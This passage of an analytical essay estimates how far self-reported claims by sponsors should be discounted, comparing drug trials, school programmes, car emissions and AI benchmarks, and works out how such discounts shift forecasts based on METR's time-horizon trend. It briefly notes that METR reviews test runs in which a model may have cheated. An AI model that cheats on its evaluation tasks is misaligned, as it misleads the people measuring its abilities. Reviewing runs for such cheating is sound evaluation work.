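| Failing products only | 75% | 52% | 1.4 | 59% |
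| Both kinds, in proportion | 95% | 32% | 3.0 | 75% |
| Working products as far as possible | 100% | 27% | 3.7 | 79% |
| Honest tests of better products (77% of them work) | 75% | 25% | 3.0 | 91% |

If the extra favourable results in sponsored research all come from products that don't work, a favourable sponsored result is much weaker evidence than a favourable independent one. If they arise because sponsors run larger trials that rarely miss a real effect, it is slightly stronger evidence. If sponsors simply fund better products, readers should be more confident that a product works after a favourable sponsored result than after a favourable independent one.

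The ratio of 1.27 is the same in every row. To choose between the rows, a reader needs to know how often sponsored studies favour products that fail, but for most products nobody knows whether they fail. Passive smoking was an exception because the science was eventually settled.

### The measured discounts side by side

Studies that measure the size of an effect are more useful. The table shows, for each study, the share of the maker's claimed advantage that a reader would have to remove to match the other figure. The advantage is over placebo or a comparison drug for drugs, and over guessing for GPQA, the science test.

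| Claim | Maker's or published figure | Comparison figure | Discount | Cases covered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| AI scores on GPQA Diamond, points above guessing | 53 | 52 | 2% | Seven developers, one model each |
| Matched drug trials, if the true benefit is 10 points | 11.2 | 10 | 11% | 264 meta-analyses |
| Newer antidepressants, effect size | 0.29 | 0.24 | 17% | 30 trials in the FDA's files |
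| Older antidepressants, effect size | 0.41 | 0.31 | 24% | 74 trials in the FDA's files |
| Psychiatric drugs, standard deviations | 0.65 | 0.47 | 28% | 509 published trials |
| School programmes, relative effect | 1.7 | 1 | 41% | Evaluations in a US government database |
| Epic's first sepsis model, AUC above 0.5 | 0.26–0.33 | 0.13 | 50–61% | One product at one hospital |
| o3 on FrontierMath, problems solved | 25% | 10% | 60% | One well-known dispute |
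| Fall in new cars' CO₂ from 2001 to 2017, g/km | 51 | 19 | 63% | Average new car in the European Union |

The five rows from matched drug trials to school programmes are roughly comparable, because each covers many cases that were not selected for having gone wrong, and each concerns a benefit measured against a control group. They differ in what they compare, however. The antidepressant figures compare journal articles with a regulator's files, while the figures for psychiatric drugs and school programmes compare the maker's studies with studies by others. The 11% is also very uncertain, since its interval runs from a 28% discount to a benefit that sponsors understated.

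Company sponsorship explains only part of the inflation that a discount in this range corrects. In publicly funded trials of talking therapies, the estimated benefit fell by 25% once researchers added the unpublished results. The full discount is appropriate for estimating the true figure, whatever caused the inflation, but a smaller one is appropriate for judging how much less to trust a company than a university.

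The GPQA figure measures something narrower than the drug figures do. Epoch AI gave the models the same 198 questions again, which is more like re-reading a drug trial's records than running a new trial. The figure shows that developers report their scores on that test accurately, but not whether the test exaggerates what their models can do. SPAR's average gap of 5 points combines too many set-ups to belong in the table.

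The three largest discounts shouldn't serve as a base rate for AI. Epic's first sepsis model and o3 are single cases that became known because the outside result was so much worse, and the car figure mostly reflects a laboratory test that no longer matched road driving.

Readers should expect to subtract about a point from a benchmark score that outsiders can re-run, and more if the developer chose an unusual set-up. For a measured benefit that nobody outside the company can check, the comparable rows suggest a discount of roughly 10% to 40%. A starting point of 30% is defensible, towards the upper end of that range because no regulator holds the results that AI developers don't publish.

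Applying that 30% discount to Anthropic's staff poll modestly lowers the reported output from 4 times the original level to 3.1 times, because the discount applies only to the gain of 3. Reaching Greenblatt's 1.55 by discounting alone would require removing 82% of the gain, twice the largest discount in the comparable rows, so most of that disagreement must be about what the poll measured.

### Moving from a borrowed figure to direct evidence

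The 30% comes from drugs and schools, and a reader should rely on it less as people check more AI claims. A standard way of doing this is to treat the borrowed figure as if it were worth a certain number of checks:

discount = (k × b + n × x) ÷ (k + n)

Here b is the borrowed discount, n is the number of AI claims of the same kind that outsiders have checked, x is the average discount those checks called for, and k is the number of checks that the borrowed figure is worth. The value of k depends on two things, how much the right discount varies from one claim to the next and how unsure the reader is that the borrowed average applies to AI:

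k = (spread between claims ÷ uncertainty about the borrowed average)²

Suppose the right discount for companies' internal claims varies with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and the reader's uncertainty about the 30% average has a standard deviation of 15 points. Then k is (30/15)², or 4.

1. With no direct checks, the discount is 30%.
2. One check finds no exaggeration. The discount falls to (4 × 30 + 0) ÷ 5, or 24%.
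3. Ten more checks call for an average discount of 5%. The discount falls to (4 × 30 + 0 + 50) ÷ 15, or about 11%.

METR's outside assessment of Anthropic could count as the first of those checks, since METR found a speed-up at least as large as the company's own estimate. It isn't quite a full check, because METR relied on Anthropic's data.

Where claims vary little, the borrowed figure should carry almost no weight after the first re-run. The gaps on GPQA had a spread of about 2% of the advantage over guessing, which makes k about 0.02. If a single re-run supports a 2% discount, the formula gives 2.5%, and after seven such re-runs it gives 2%. Still taking 30% off GPQA scores because of what happened with antidepressants would ignore the much better evidence from the re-runs.

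The rule needs a fair sample of checks, not just the failures that make the news or the matches that companies advertise. Checks of one kind of claim also provide little evidence about another. If seven GPQA scores prove accurate, they count as seven checks of GPQA scores but perhaps only one check of benchmark scores in general, and they don't count as a check of a staff poll.

The formula applies to measured quantities, which can be overstated by 30%, for example, but not to a company's verdict that its model is safe. To judge that verdict, a reader has to ask how likely the company would have been to give it if the model were dangerous.

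### What a discount does to a forecast

A 30% exaggeration matters little to a forecast of a quantity that grows exponentially. Suppose developers report a quantity that doubles every T months, and the true value is always lower by a constant share d.

1. The true value is 1 − d times the reported value.
2. To reach a level that the reported value has already reached, the true value must grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − d).
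3. That takes log₂(1 ÷ (1 − d)) doublings, at T months each.

The delay is therefore:

delay = T × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − d))

With a doubling time of four months, the delays are:

| Constant discount | Delay |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.6 months |
| 30% | 2.1 months |
| 41% | 3.0 months |
| 60% | 5.3 months |
| 90% | 13.3 months |

A constant discount doesn't change the growth rate, so it shifts every forecast date by the same amount. This holds only if the discount applies to the quantity that is growing, such as the length of task a model can complete. A 2% discount on a GPQA score doesn't imply a 2% discount on task length.

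A growing bias does more damage than a constant one because it makes progress look faster than it is. This happened with cars, where the gap between official and real emissions widened for years. Suppose reported figures double every four months and are accurate at first, but after 24 months the true value is 30% below the reported one. The reported value has then grown 64-fold, while the true value has grown 0.7 × 64, or about 45-fold. That is 5.5 doublings, so the true doubling time is 4.4 months. A forecaster who extended the reported trend for ten more doublings would predict reaching that level about six months too early.

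METR's time horizon is the best-known trend of this kind. In January METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023. In November METR extended its tests to longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review account, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

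METR runs these tests itself, so the trend needs no discount for self-reporting. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes how it tries out each model on a small set of tasks to find a suitable harness, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. People review the runs in which the model may have cheated. To find out how hard the tasks are, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and estimates the difficulty of the rest.

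Even if developers had produced these figures, exaggeration could not easily explain the recent pace. METR estimated that the doubling time since 2019 was 197 days. To make a true doubling time of 197 days look like 131 days for two years, developers would have had to increase their exaggeration from nothing to 73% of the reported figure.

### Uncertainty that has nothing to do with sponsors

The ordinary uncertainty in time horizons is much larger than any plausible discount. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. A 30% discount would lower the estimate to 8.4 hours, well inside that interval. At the recent pace, growing from 5.3 to 66 hours would take nearly 16 months, while growing from 8.4 back to 12 would take about two. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the uncertainty to a shortage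 of very long tasks and the use of guesses for how long people would need. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's earlier set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023, and a larger set gave 131 days. This difference of about a fifth is roughly twice the change that a bias growing to 30% over two years would cause, although the two estimates' uncertainty intervals overlap.

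*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but the horizons were less stable. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about five months of progress. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so this one reasonable correction would cancel most or all of a 30% discount.

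Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time a person needs to do it. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for an AI as tasks that take them 30, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The delay formula treats all doublings as equally hard, so it is most reliable over short stretches of the trend.

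### Discounting a growth rate

A discount has a much larger effect when it applies to the speed of progress than when it applies to a level. Suppose an advance would take 24 months at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace, it takes 12 months. If the true gain is 30% smaller, the pace is 1.7 times the old one and the advance takes about 14 months. This two-month error would be larger for a more distant target, whereas a constant error in a level would stay the same.

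Claims about work inside AI companies therefore matter much more to forecasters than a few points on a benchmark, but they also have the weakest evidence. Mowshowitz gives METR's overall range for the recent acceleration at Anthropic as about 1.3 to 3 times. Across that range, the same advance could take 8 to 18 months. A 30% discount moves the date by two months, so here too the forecast depends less on how much a reader trusts Anthropic than on how METR interpreted the data it saw.

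### Disagreements too large for a discount

The delay formula also works in reverse. If two people accept the same trend but expect an AI milestone at different dates, it gives the discount that would explain the difference. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a disagreement of two months needs a discount of about 28%, which the record from other industries could support. A disagreement of one year needs 86%, and one of five years needs more than 99.99%. Nobody has measured a funding effect close to that size in a quantity of this kind. People whose dates are years apart must disagree about something else, such as whether the trend will continue or whether the tests measure the abilities that matter.

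*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues against benchmark tests by comparing time horizons projected from their scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI's work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's recent pace, these gaps amount to almost two years of progress.

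The lower figures in Naam's comparison come from the developers, so discounting them for bias would widen the gap. The projected horizons are not METR measurements but conversions of scores on other benchmarks into hours, and the internal work is probably messier than METR's tasks. But if Naam is even roughly right, the benchmarks overstate what AI can do in ordinary research by far more than any company has been caught overstating its scores.

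METR's own results give some support to this explanation. Its standard tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can check, and METR has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America reports that the November update included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

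The recent acceleration may be confined to the same kind of checkable work. Epoch AI found it on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so companies can train models on the results. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

A discount can explain a dispute about which of two closely matched models is ahead, or whether a milestone is a few months nearer or further. It can also explain part of the gap between a company's account of its own productivity and an outsider's. It can't explain a dispute about whether success at software tasks will carry over to choosing a research direction, because two people could agree on every score and still disagree about that. An independent re-run of the same tests would give neither of them a reason to change their mind.
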